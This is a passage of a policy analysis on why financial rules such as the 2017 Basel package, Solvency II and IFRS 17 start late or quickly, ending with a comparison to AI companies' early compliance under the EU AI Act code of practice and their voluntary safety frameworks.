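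The content changed along with the date. The proposed increase in requirements fell from 16% to 9%, and was then replaced by a small cut. The 16% was for all affected banking groups and the 9% only for the largest, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. According to Gayed, the agencies estimate that a companion rule will also lower the main capital requirement for smaller institutions, those with less than $100 billion of assets, by 7.1%.

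Whether that makes the final rule worse depends on the purpose of the 2017 package. The Committee wanted to make banks' figures more comparable, not to raise overall capital much. Bowman argues in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* (2026) that the new version "right-size[s] calibrations to match actual risk". On that view, the agencies used the delay to correct a mistake. Supporters of the 2023 version can answer that the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March of that year was a good reason to want banks to hold more capital, and that banks gained extra years under the old rules and then an easier rule.

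### The EU and UK wait for the American rule

Delays in the United States led other countries to postpone rules they had ready, especially those on market risk. The table shows start dates in some of the main banking centres.

| Jurisdiction | Credit-risk rules | Market-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| First international date | January 2022 | 2019 |
| Revised international date | January 2023 | January 2023 |
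| Canada | 2023 | 2023–24 |
| Japan (internationally active banks) | March 2024 | March 2024 |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| EU | January 2025 | January 2027, as set in June 2025 |
| UK | January 2027 | January 2027; January 2028 for banks' own models, as proposed in July 2025 |
| United States | None by early December 2026 | None by early December 2026 |

The EU passed its version of the package in 2024 and applied most of it in January 2025, three years after the original date. The United States did not cause that delay, because the European Commission had already chosen January 2025 when it proposed the law in October 2021. The 2024 law did, however, allow the Commission to postpone the market-risk part by up to two years if other large jurisdictions fell behind. The Commission used one of those years in July 2024 and the other in June 2025, saying both times that EU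 banks should not have to compete under stricter rules than their American rivals. A third general postponement would need a new law. In November 2025 the Commission began to consult instead on temporary relief that would soften the effect on banks for the first three years.

In Britain the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, postponed the whole package. In November 2022 it proposed that the rules start in January 2025. It then moved the start to July 2025, which was also the date in the American proposal. In September 2024, after a general election had delayed its announcement, it chose January 2026. In January 2025 it postponed the start to January 2027 and said it wanted to see what the United States would do. In July 2025 it proposed the further delay for banks' own market-risk models.

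The PRA shortened the phase-in but kept January 2030 as the date when the output floor reaches its full level of 72.5%. Compared with the Committee's original schedule, the British floor will therefore start five years late but reach its full level three years late.

Both authorities worried about trading in particular because it can easily move between countries. An investment fund can place the same interest-rate contract with a bank in Paris, London or New York, whereas a French household will not shop for a mortgage in New York. If the new rules require more capital for a set of trades, those trades become more expensive, and a bank still under the old rules can charge less. The trades may then move to that bank, which holds less capital against them, so the stricter country loses business and the financial system is no safer.

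Japan, Canada and Switzerland had the same worry and went ahead anyway, so the American delay did not force anyone to wait. Waiting also burdens banks that prepared on time, since they have to keep a new system ready while they report under the old one. And the argument could justify waiting indefinitely. The Committee exists partly to stop countries from competing through weak rules, but if each large member will move only with the others, the slowest one sets the date for all of them. Even Canada, one of the earliest to act, stopped partway in February 2025, when its regulator froze the output floor at 67.5% until further notice because other countries' plans were so uncertain.

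### Five causes of slippage

The history of the 2017 package contains at least five different causes of delay. Some of them are easier to isolate than others.

The pandemic looks like the clearest case of a shock causing delay. Within weeks of the first lockdowns, the oversight group postponed all the dates by exactly twelve months and gave its reason. But a shock can also provide an excuse for members that were going to be late anyway. The EU had no proposal until October 2021, two months before the original start date, and the United States took almost two years longer. The extra year probably changed little for either of them except how late they officially were.

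Problems in the technical drafting caused the early delay to the market risk rules. The Committee published the rules in 2016, learned that parts of them did not work as intended, and spent three years revising them. No election or crisis held up the work. Banks pressed for many of the changes, so drafting and lobbying overlap even here. But the Committee did rewrite the calculations and the tests for models, and this kind of delay can improve a rule.

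The best period for judging the effect of lobbying is the fourteen months after July 2023. The officials who had proposed an increase of 16% were ready to accept a much smaller one by September 2024. This was before the election and under the same president, so a change of government can't explain the shift. The lobbying campaign is the obvious candidate, but officials also had new data and objections from outside the banking industry, which would have had some influence even without the campaign's advertisements.

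After the change of government, new leaders dropped a plan that their predecessors had already weakened. They published their own in March 2026, about fourteen months after the January 2025 inauguration. The lobbying campaign contributed to this delay by keeping the rule unfinished until an election could decide its fate. A proposal is much easier to drop than a final rule, which American agencies can undo only by going through the whole process of proposal and comment again.

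The last two years of delay to the EU's market-risk rules, and at least one year of the delay in Britain, came from waiting for rivals, as the Commission and the PRA both said. Their claim is believable because the EU had finished the law and applied the rest of it on schedule, so drafting problems or a lack of political will can't explain why it held back this one part.

These causes tend to trigger one another. The industry campaign in the United States pushed the rule past an election, and the election led to a fresh start, which led the United Kingdom and the European Union to wait. The delays in these three large jurisdictions are therefore not independent evidence of how long such rules take.

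### Four other financial rules

Four other rules from the same period, on derivatives, insurance, accounting and cryptoassets, suggest that late starts like that of the 2017 package are common, though delays as long as the American one are not.

| Rule | Agreed text | First planned start | Actual start | Slippage at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin for uncleared derivatives | September 2013 | December 2015 | September 2016 (US, Japan, Canada); February 2017 (EU) | 9 months; 14 months |
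| Solvency II | November 2009 | November 2012 | January 2016 | 38 months |
| IFRS 17 | May 2017 | January 2021 | January 2023 | 24 months |
| Banks' cryptoassets | December 2022 | January 2025 | January 2026 in Hong Kong; no date in the US | At least 12 months |

#### Margin for uncleared derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. After 2008, regulators pushed standard derivatives into clearing houses, which stand between the two sides and pay if one of them fails. For derivatives that don't go through a clearing house, the Basel Committee and the International Organization of Securities Commissions, its counterpart for securities markets, agreed that the two sides should give each other collateral, known as margin. When a contract moves against one firm, that firm hands over variation margin equal to its loss. Initial margin covers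 the further loss a firm might suffer while it replaces the contracts of a partner that has failed.

The rules on initial margin were to apply to the largest firms first, starting in December 2015 with those that had more than €3 trillion of such contracts and ending in December 2019 with those that had more than €8 billion. In March 2015 the two committees moved the start to September 2016 because firms and national authorities needed more time to build systems and write rules. The United States, Japan and Canada met the new date. The EU announced in June 2016 that it would miss it, and its largest firms started five months after the American ones. Hong Kong, Singapore and Australia then delayed too. Because the EU was late this time, the pattern of waiting does not depend on American politics.

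Smaller firms waited longer. In 2019 the committees gave the last group an extra year, and in 2020 they added another because of the pandemic. That group started in September 2022, 33 months later than first planned, whereas the largest American firms had been nine months late. Some countries have taken longer. The Basel Committee recorded that one more member adopted the margin rules in the year to September 2025, almost a decade after they were first due.

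#### Solvency II

Solvency II, the EU's capital law for insurers, was delayed after the European Parliament and the member states' governments had adopted it in November 2009. It was originally due to apply three years after adoption. It replaced rules from the 1970s that based an insurer's required capital mainly on the volume of its premiums and claims. The new law requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in two hundred.

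To apply that test, an insurer must estimate the present value of promises that may fall due in thirty years, and that value depends heavily on interest rates. In the euro crisis, rates on safe bonds fell, while the market value of many bonds that insurers owned swung widely. Life insurers that expected to pay every claim could look close to insolvent for a few months. The EU also needed a second law to adapt the first to a new EU treaty and a new insurance authority, and governments and Parliament argued for years over how that law should smooth these swings. They reached a deal only in November 2013.

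Legislators postponed Solvency II twice. They passed one short law in September 2012, seven weeks before it was due to apply, and another in December 2013, three weeks before the new date. Without these delays, insurers would have had to follow a law whose central calculations were still in dispute. Solvency II has applied since January 2016, but insurers can spread part of its effect over sixteen years, until 2032.

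The GDPR, by contrast, started on time, probably because it was complete when legislators adopted it. Solvency II left much of its detail to later rules, and events made the assumptions behind those rules outdated.

#### IFRS 17

IFRS 17 is an accounting standard for insurance contracts, written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Like a Basel standard, it binds companies only once their country or the EU has adopted it. Its predecessor, a 2004 stopgap, let insurers keep their existing national methods, so investors could not easily compare a French insurer with a Canadian one.

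The IASB issued IFRS 17 in May 2017 and gave companies until January 2021 to apply it. European insurers soon asked for two more years and for changes to the standard. The IASB first offered one year. In March 2020, after working through a long list of concerns, it moved the date to January 2023 to give companies time to build the amendments into their systems. The decision came in the first weeks of the pandemic, but the IASB had been debating the amendments since 2018.

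IFRS 17 took effect on its second date, January 2023, when insurers in Europe, Canada and elsewhere began to use it. The EU had adopted the standard in November 2021, with an exemption from one disputed requirement. US insurers follow US accounting rules, so other countries did not have to wait for the United States. IFRS 17 has the simplest history of the four rules. The board that wrote it found faults in the finished text and took two years to fix them.

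#### Banks' cryptoassets

The Basel Committee agreed on its standard for cryptoassets in December 2022, a month after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. The standard gives assets such as bitcoin a risk weight of 1,250%. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, a bank must hold capital equal to the full value of these assets (1,250% × 8% = 100%), so it could lose the whole holding without losing any of its depositors' money. The standard also limits a bank's total exposure to such assets to 2% of its main capital.

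Members were due to apply the standard from January 2025. In May 2024 the oversight group gave them another year, and the Basel Committee then tightened some of the conditions for stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency. By the Committee's count, only two members adopted the standard in the year to September 2025.

By then American policy had shifted under the Trump administration to promoting the crypto industry, and in July 2025 Congress passed a law to regulate stablecoins. Under the Basel standard, even a well-backed stablecoin could fall into the harshest category if it ran on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Singapore put off its rules until 2027 at the earliest, while Hong Kong met the revised deadline of January 2026. Two months later the oversight group approved a review of specific parts of the standard,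 "in light of recent cryptoasset market developments," as the Basel Committee put it. Hong Kong may have to change its rules again as a result.

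## Financial rules that bound within days or months

Even Basel 2.5, the quickest of the capital packages, gave countries almost two and a half years between the agreed text and the start date. Some other financial rules have bound firms overnight or within a few months. In each case an authority used a power it already had instead of waiting for a new law.

### The short-selling bans of September 2008

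A short seller borrows shares for a fee, sells them, and later buys them back to return, making a profit if the price has fallen by more than the fee. After Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, other banks' shares fell sharply, and regulators feared that short sellers were pushing them down further. A falling share price can frighten a bank's lenders into withdrawing their money, even if most of its loans are sound.

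On 18 September 2008, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) banned short selling shares in financial companies, starting at midnight (JD Supra, 2008). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, issued its own order the same day. It took effect one minute after midnight and covered the shares of 799 companies (SEC, 2008). Both rules were binding within four days of Lehman's bankruptcy, and traders had a few hours' notice at most.

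Neither regulator needed a new law. The SEC used section 12(k)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which lets it issue an emergency order for ten business days and extend it to a total of 30 calendar days if the emergency continues. Two months earlier, it had used the same power for a narrower order that required short sellers of certain financial firms' shares to borrow the shares, or arrange to, before selling (Cahill, *SEC Issues Emergency Order Temporarily Regulating Short-Sales of Certain Financial Institutions' Securities*, 2008). The FSA amended its existing code of conduct for traders (O'Sullivan and Weingarten, *U.K. Prohibition on the Short Selling of Financial Stocks*, 2008).

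The bans were short. On 2 October the SEC (2008) extended its order until three business days after the president signed the bank rescue bill then before Congress, but no later than 17 October. He signed it the next day, so the American ban ended on 8 October, after 20 days. The British ban covered 34 companies and lasted until 16 January 2009, according to Risk.net's *FSA lifts short-selling ban but disclosure rules stay*. The FSA still required large short positions to be disclosed until the end of June.

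Economists later found little sign that the bans had worked. Ekkehart Boehmer, Charles Jones and Xiaoyan Zhang found that under the American ban, short selling in large companies' shares fell by about 77%, while share prices seemed unaffected. Trading became more expensive in the shares of all but the smallest companies. Alessandro Beber and Marco Pagano compared 30 countries and found that bans made shares harder to trade and prices slower to respond to news. The bans did not support prices, except possibly in the United States, where the government announced its plan to rescue the banks on the day the ban began. The FSA also acknowledged that its ban had made trading harder. In December 2008 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, told Reuters that, on balance, the SEC would not impose the ban again.

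A consultation might have exposed some of these problems, but a regulator that acts overnight has no time to hold one. If this was a mistake, the time limit in the American law at least ended it quickly.

### The 2009 stress tests

By early 2009 investors doubted that the biggest American banks could survive a deep recession, although all of them reported more capital than the rules required. The Treasury and the bank regulators responded with a stress test, an estimate of how much a bank would lose if the economy did badly. The table gives the main dates, most of them from *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

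| Date in 2009 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Treasury announces the plan | 0 |
| 25 February | Regulators announce the start of the tests | 15 |
| 24 April | Federal Reserve publishes the method | 73 |
| 7 May | Regulators publish each bank's result | 86 |
| 8 June | Banks that need capital submit plans | 118 |
| 9 November | Deadline for having the capital | 272 |

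The Federal Reserve's *Agencies to Begin Forward-Looking Economic Assessments* (2009) promised to finish by the end of April, so slippage was one week.

The tests covered the 19 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, with more than $100 billion of assets. Each estimated its losses and income for 2009 and 2010 under two scenarios, one close to what forecasters expected and one worse. More than 150 examiners and analysts then spent ten weeks checking and adjusting the figures (Bernanke 2009, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*). At the end of the worse scenario, each company had to have common equity of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets, and a broader measure of capital, which included some preferred shares, of at least 6%.

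For example, a bank with risk-weighted assets of 100 and common equity of 5 might lose 7 in the worse scenario and have 5 of income and reserves to offset part of the loss. Its equity would fall to 3, so it would have to add 1 now, even if it met every existing minimum.

Ten of the 19 banks needed more capital, $185 billion in total. By May they had already covered about $110 billion of it, mainly by raising money or agreeing deals to do so, and they had six months to find the other $75 billion. By the deadline the ten had added more than $77 billion, including $39 billion from issuing new shares and similar securities and $23 billion from converting preferred shares into common equity, according to the Federal Reserve (2009). Only GMAC, a car-finance company, fell short, and it received $3.8 billion of public money on 30 December.

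Bernanke said that the 4% and 6% targets did "not represent a new capital standard". Tarullo, who oversaw bank regulation at the Federal Reserve from 2009 to 2017, disagrees in substance. He writes in *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* (2024) that the test "essentially created" a requirement for common equity, since the existing 4% minimum let banks count other kinds of capital. The Basel III minimum for common equity did not apply to the largest American banks until January 2014, more than four years after the stress-test deadline.

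Public money made the short deadline less dangerous. The Treasury had promised to provide the capital if investors refused to buy a bank's shares, on terms unattractive enough that banks preferred to raise it themselves. The promise made banks less likely to meet the deadline by cutting loans. The Treasury later closed the fund it had set up for this without investing anything from it (GMAC's money came from a separate programme for the car industry). A regulator without such a fund could not safely copy the timetable.

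### The countercyclical capital buffer

Basel III's countercyclical buffer is a capital requirement that a national authority can change without writing a new rule. It is meant to counter banks' tendency to lend too freely in a boom and too little in the slump that follows. When credit is growing fast, the authority can make banks hold extra common equity, usually up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. When losses arrive, it can release the buffer so that banks can absorb them and keep lending. As with the conservation buffer, a bank that falls short faces limits on payouts.

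An increase normally takes effect up to 12 months after the announcement, and a cut can take effect at once. The Basel Committee's guide to setting the rate is the "credit-to-GDP gap", which compares a country's private debt, as a share of its economy, with the long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of two percentage points and 2.5% from ten points upwards. Between those points the formula is:

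buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of six points therefore suggests a buffer of 1.25%. The authority has to consider the guide but does not have to follow it, so the buffer is only partly automatic. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which proposes a similar buffer for AI developers, calls this arrangement "guided discretion". Britain, for example, raised its buffer in 2017 even though its gap was well below zero.

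The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sets the British rate, and its decisions from 2016 to 2022 show how the notice period has worked.

| Decision | Change in the buffer | Planned effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 0% to 0.5% | March 2017 | Cancelled in July 2016, after the Brexit referendum |
| June 2017 | 0% to 0.5% | June 2018 | On time |
| November 2017 | 0.5% to 1% | November 2018 | On time |
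| December 2019 | 1% to 2% | December 2020 | Cancelled in March 2020 |
| March 2020 | 1% to 0% | Same day | On time |
| December 2021 | 0% to 1% | December 2022 | On time |
| July 2022 | 1% to 2% | July 2023 | On time |

The buffer changed fastest on 11 March 2020, in the first weeks of the pandemic, when the Bank of England cut it with immediate effect. A bank with £100 billion of British risk-weighted assets could use £1 billion of capital that day without facing limits on its payouts. The Bank said the cut would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses.

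But two of the six increases never took effect, because a shock arrived during the notice period. The committee had decided in December 2019 that banks should have a buffer of 2%, yet they entered the pandemic with 1%. A year's notice is short compared with the Basel timetables, but it can still be too long for a tool that has to be in place before a shock.

The buffer also avoids some of the delay that the market-risk rules faced as countries waited for their rivals to act. Under Basel III, other member countries must apply the British rate, up to 2.5%, to their own banks' loans to British borrowers. A French bank in London therefore gains no advantage from a lower rate in France, and Britain does not have to negotiate each increase.

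### The yearly list of globally important banks

The failure of a very large bank can damage the whole financial system, so the largest must hold extra common equity. Each November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), working with the Basel Committee and national authorities, publishes a list of these banks, sorted into "buckets" by their scores on measures such as size and complexity. The extra requirement is 1% of risk-weighted assets in the lowest bucket, 1.5% in the second and 2% in the third, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai (2026).

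A bank that moves up a bucket has time to prepare. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) states that a higher requirement applies "from January fourteen months later". That list moved Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and Bank of America up a bucket, so their higher requirements take effect on 1 January 2027, two years after the end-2024 data used for the list.

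The newest list, dated 25 November 2026, again has 29 banks. BNP Paribas moved up from the second bucket to the third and MUFG moved down from the second to the first, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). Under the standing timetable, BNP Paribas's extra requirement will rise from 1.5% to 2% in January 2028. MUFG's can fall to 1% immediately, unless its national authority delays the cut.

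Nobody has to negotiate these changes, because the formula and the notice period are already in place. Changing the formula takes longer. The Basel Committee agreed on the current version in July 2018 and first used it in the assessment based on end-2021 data. In March 2026 its oversight group approved a new review of how transparent the method is and who controls it.

### What made the fast cases possible

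All four measures used existing legal powers, and in each country it was clear who could use them. The SEC and the FSA consulted each other in September 2008, but neither needed the other's consent. The American stress tests involved several agencies, which could settle disputes by vote but rarely needed to, according to GAO.

The duties were also simple. The short-selling bans required traders to stop doing something, which takes no preparation. The stress tests took extensive analysis, but each bank received a single figure for the capital it had to find. The countercyclical buffer and the list of important banks change one number in a calculation that banks already make. By contrast, Solvency II and the 2017 Basel package required new calculations and computer systems.

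Having few firms to regulate helped in some cases. Regulators could examine 19 banks one by one in ten weeks, but not thousands. However, the American short-selling ban applied to anyone who traded the shares of 799 companies, so a simple prohibition can bind quickly even when it covers many people.

Loosening the two standing rules can take effect the same day, but tightening them takes 12 to 14 months because banks need time to raise capital. The longer figure is the relevant one for planners estimating how quickly these rules can restrict firms.

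### Counting the years of earlier lawmaking

A sceptic could say these measures were fast only because others had already done the slow work. The table lists that earlier work alongside the time each use took.

| Measure | Earlier work | Time from decision to duty |
|---|---|---|
| American short-selling ban | Emergency power in law since 1990 | Hours |
| American stress tests | Power over individual banks' capital since 1983 | Six months from results to deadline |
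| British countercyclical buffer | International text in December 2010; first increase took effect in June 2018 | 12 months for an increase |
| List of important banks | First list in November 2011; extra capital from January 2016 | About 14 months for an increase |

A rule that relies on a new power can take years to bind the first time. British banks first had to meet a countercyclical buffer seven and a half years after the Basel Committee published Basel III, and only the last of those years was the notice period. Similarly, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which monitored the bank rescue for Congress, said the stress tests built on existing capital requirements. If a country has no law and no regulator for a risk, any estimate of when a rule will bind should include the years needed to create them.

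The objection is much weaker for later uses of a power, because the power already exists. If creating a power takes seven years and using it takes one, the first duty takes effect after eight years, but the next can take effect one year after someone decides on it.

Lawmakers also did not have to predict the exact problem. In 1983, during the Latin American debt crisis, Congress gave regulators the power to order individual banks to hold more capital. It created the SEC's emergency power after the stock market crash of 1987. Regulators later used both powers in a crisis that began with American mortgages. A broad power can therefore save time on an unforeseen risk, provided that the authority already supervises the right firms. The examiners who ran the stress tests already had access to the banks' managers and internal data, which a new regulator would have needed time to get.

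The money behind the stress tests came from the rescue act of October 2008, which Congress passed about two weeks after the Treasury sent it a first draft. Legislators can evidently move fast when markets are collapsing, but this law mainly offered banks help. It is less clear that Congress could have agreed as quickly on strict new duties for them.

### Temporary and narrow rules

Emergency measures tend to be temporary by design, and permanent replacements take longer. The EU's law on short selling applied from November 2012, more than four years after the bans that followed Lehman's failure. It set common disclosure duties and gave regulators standard powers to impose bans. The 2009 stress test was a one-time exercise for 19 companies. Congress made stress tests a yearly requirement in July 2010, and the Federal Reserve finished the rule that tied them to banks' capital plans at the end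 of 2011.

Once the tests were permanent, they became harder to change. Banks wanted predictable results so they could plan their dividends, and their trade associations argued that the Federal Reserve had to consult the public before changing its models or scenarios. Tarullo estimates that consultation takes at least six months for any rule that attracts significant comment.

The recession scenario for the Federal Reserve's 2020 bank stress test was only weeks old when the pandemic made it out of date in March. The Federal Reserve's rules allowed it to start again with a new scenario, but it kept using the old one until June, alongside a less detailed analysis of the pandemic. Its head of supervision said there was no time to restart the test and still meet the usual deadline, although in 2009 regulators had designed and run the first stress test in about as many weeks as remained. Tarullo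 blames the decision on institutional habit as well as pressure from banks, though he concedes that an outsider cannot know how much either mattered. The Federal Reserve ran a full test with an updated scenario later in 2020 but did not use the results to set banks' capital requirements.

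## What firms do before a rule binds

Basel III's capital requirements were due to take full effect in January 2019, but the large international banks in the Basel Committee's surveys had all met the main target by the end of 2014. If firms usually move that early, the dates in the law overstate the real delay, and legal delays would be less of a problem for AI too. Whether we can generalize from this case depends on why the banks moved early and whether they treat other kinds of rules the same way.

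### How the Basel Committee tracked the banks

The Committee first measured the gap for the end of 2009 and now does so twice a year. Banks volunteer confidential figures to their national supervisors. The Committee then estimates how much more capital each bank would need if the final rules already applied in full, assuming that banks do nothing to adapt.

The average ratio can meet the target while many banks are still short, because one bank's surplus does not cover another's shortfall. Suppose two banks each have risk-weighted assets of 100, and one has common equity of 10 while the other has 4.2. Their average ratio is 7.1%, just above the 7% target, but the second bank needs another 2.8 of common equity.

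The first figures in the table come from the Basel Committee's *Results of the comprehensive quantitative impact study* (2010). The 2011 figures come from its *Results of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2011* and *Results of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 31 December 2011*, and the 2013 figures come from Banking Day's *'Most' banks pass Basel III monitoring*.

| Date of the data | Large banks' average common equity ratio under full Basel III | Total shortfall against the 7% target | Basel III minimum due at the time |
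|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2009 | 5.7% | €577 billion | None |
| June 2011 | 7.1% | €485.6 billion | None |
| End of 2011 | 7.7% | €374.1 billion | None |
| End of 2013 | 10.2% | €15.1 billion | 3.5% |

The shortfall shrank by about 97% in four years. The rules first applied to the largest banks in the EU and the United States on 1 January 2014, so these banks had almost closed the gap to the 2019 target before they had to meet even the lower starting minimum. The shortfall was €3.9 billion by June 2014, according to Investment Executive, and the Basel Committee found no shortfall at the end of that year.

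The samples changed between exercises, so the figures are not perfectly comparable. The Basel Committee also warned that its first estimate might be too low, because it had to leave out some banks that were probably short of capital. The test did not get easier, though, since the 2013 target included the extra requirement for globally important banks.

The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) covers 150 banks in the first half of 2025. The 101 large banks had an average capital ratio of 13.9% under the 2010 version of Basel III and would have had 13.4% under the 2017 package. The whole sample was €1.0 billion short of the full 2017 requirements, which is about what the large banks earned in one day, given their profit of €182.4 billion over the six months. *Basileia III* (Alves, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the ratio was again 13.9% under the 2010 version and would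 have been 13.6% under the 2017 package, and that the large banks were €1.2 billion short.

Risk.net's *Higher market risk raises Basel III capital shortfall to €36bn* dates from when the 2017 package was due to take full effect in 2027. The shortfall has since almost disappeared, although the United States still has no final rule. But this is weak evidence that American banks prepared early, because the package would have lowered the minimum capital requirement by an average of 1.7% for the banks from the Americas in the mid-2025 exercise. Many of them therefore had no need to build up capital.

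### Why banks did not wait

At the end of 2009, the shortfall was nearly three times the large banks' annual profits before dividends. Benjamin Cohen and Michela Scatigna, economists at the BIS, examined how 94 large banks raised their capital ratios in the following years. Most of the increase came from retained profits, and a smaller part from a shift towards assets with lower risk weights. On average, the banks continued to expand their lending.

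Investors had a reason to ask for this. Governors had announced the final numbers in September 2010, so anyone with a bank's accounts could estimate how far it was from meeting them. A bank that was far behind might later have to sell new shares at a bad price or cut its dividend, so it looked riskier than a rival that already met the requirements. Many banks began to publish "fully loaded" ratios, which ignore the phase-in. Rating agencies make the same comparison. Scope Ratings' *European Bank Capital Quarterly* (2025) estimates that the 2017 package, once fully in force, will change EU banks' ratios by between zero and 3.67 percentage points. GlobalCapital's *Fitch sees banks hit Basel III ratios early* reports that another agency, Fitch, found the globally important banks had collectively met their requirements five years early.

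Supervisors also used their authority to push banks to raise capital before Basel III applied. In October 2011, during the euro crisis, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, told the largest banks to reach a core capital ratio of 9% by June 2012. It used a looser definition of capital than Basel III's, but the deadline came eighteen months before the EU's Basel III law applied. In 2013 British regulators told the biggest lenders to reach 7% under the Basel III definitions by the end of that year, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found five of them about £27 billion short. In its yearly review of large banks' capital plans, the Federal Reserve expected a bank that wanted to raise its dividend to show that it was on course to meet Basel III.

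Some early compliance was therefore compulsory. A British bank that reached 7% in 2013 was five years ahead of the Basel timetable, but its own supervisor had set a 2013 deadline.

Supervisors still ask for much more than the Basel minimum. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, requires an average common equity ratio of 11.2% for 2026, and the banks have 16.1%, according to Retail Banker International's *ECB reduces capital requirements*. On top of the requirement, the ECB's guidance for 2026 asks banks to hold capital equal to 1.1% of risk-weighted assets, though this is not legally binding, according to FMA's *ECB keeps capital requirements broadly stable for 2026 amid persisting global challenges*. Banks with that much capital will show almost no shortfall against a 7% target, regardless of how they view the Basel Committee's timetable.

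### The rules or the recovery?

Banks would have rebuilt some of their capital after 2009 without any new rules, because profits returned and lenders wanted larger capital buffers after the panic. The rise in the average capital ratio therefore doesn't show how much Basel III contributed.

In a 2022 evaluation of its reforms, the Basel Committee tried to separate the effect of the new rules from that of the economic recovery by comparing banks according to how far they had to go. If the ratios rose only because the economy recovered, banks near the new requirements and banks far below them might be expected to improve by similar amounts. The evaluation found larger improvements among the banks that the reforms affected most, which fits the idea that banks were aiming at the new rules. This evidence is not conclusive, because the banks with the lowest ratios were often those that the crisis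 had hurt most, so they had the most to rebuild anyway, and because the Committee was assessing its own work.

Reint Gropp, Thomas Mosk, Steven Ongena and Carlo Wix used the EBA's 2011 demand to make a cleaner comparison. The EBA had picked the largest banks in each country until they covered half of that country's banking sector. A medium-sized bank could therefore be selected in a country of small banks, while a bank of the same size in a country with larger banks was left out. Both had been through the same crisis, but only the selected bank had to reach 9%. The selected banks raised their ratios more than similar banks that were not selected. They did so mainly by reducing their risk-weighted assets, including loans to businesses, and not by raising equity.

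This is good evidence that banks respond to a supervisor with a deadline eight months away, but weaker evidence about whether they respond to a law eight years away. It also supports the old argument for long phase-ins, because the banks with the short deadline cut lending, whereas those in Cohen and Scatigna's study mostly relied on profits. The share of the early improvement that came from anticipating Basel III alone is still unknown, but it was probably well below 100%.

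### Rules that firms put off

The same banks that built up capital early also lobbied for later and weaker rules, as in the American campaign of 2023. A bank that expects to need more capital can build it up while trying to change the rule, and if it succeeds, it can pay the extra capital out to shareholders.

In Europe, banks are now lobbying over the phase-in itself. In *Competitiveness in the banking sector* (2026), Bankenverband, the association of Germany's private banks, asks the EU to continue transitional rules that are due to expire by 2033, arguing that ending them would probably raise borrowing costs. Banks have little reason to adjust early. If balance sheets stay as they are, an EBA study reported by Mondo Visione projects no capital shortfall in the EU before 2030, then one of €425 million, rising to €12.7 billion once the output floor applies in full. The number of banks affected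 by the floor rises from 2 to 33, and some of these may still adjust early.

Firms make even less early effort on rules that require new systems. The capital a bank raises before a deadline is useful straight away, but money spent on a reporting system is wasted if the rule never arrives. That helps explain why Bautzer and Wilkes saw the missing American start date as a problem. Even a fixed date does not always get firms ready in time. The GDPR gave companies more than two years' notice, but in a Ponemon Institute survey for the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, published the month before the duties began, only about half expected to be ready on time.

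Exemptions can delay a rule's effect on firms past the date it legally takes effect, so measuring only to that date can understate the delay. The margin rules for derivatives generally cover only contracts signed after the rules take effect for the firms involved. Two banks that signed a thirty-year interest-rate contract the day before could keep it to maturity without exchanging initial margin. Many smaller firms also kept their exposure to each trading partner below €50 million, the level at which initial margin becomes due.

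### AI companies and the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a first test of whether AI companies behave like the banks. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. To help companies comply, independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models.

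About 25 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by 1 August 2025, a year before enforcement. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

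Signing was much easier than raising €577 billion. The duties were already law, and a company that did not sign had to show in some other way that it met them. The Commission also promised to be lenient in the first year with signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment. As in banking, a company could sign and still lobby. Weeks before it signed the code, Mistral joined dozens of other European companies in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years.

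It is harder to tell whether signatories changed what they did. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU and who therefore saw supervision from their side, describes it as very cooperative before August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, sent its first formal requests for information. It now expects providers to have worked out which duties apply to them, drafted their documents, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Nothing comparable to the Basel Committee's exercise exists for AI, so outsiders can't measure how far companies were from full compliance in 2025 or are now.

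### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

Some AI companies made commitments before any law required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, but several of the Seoul signatories had not.

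A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and commits the company to test for them and add safeguards when a model gets close to having them. Companies have acted on these commitments despite the burden. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and filters against weapons-related requests because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

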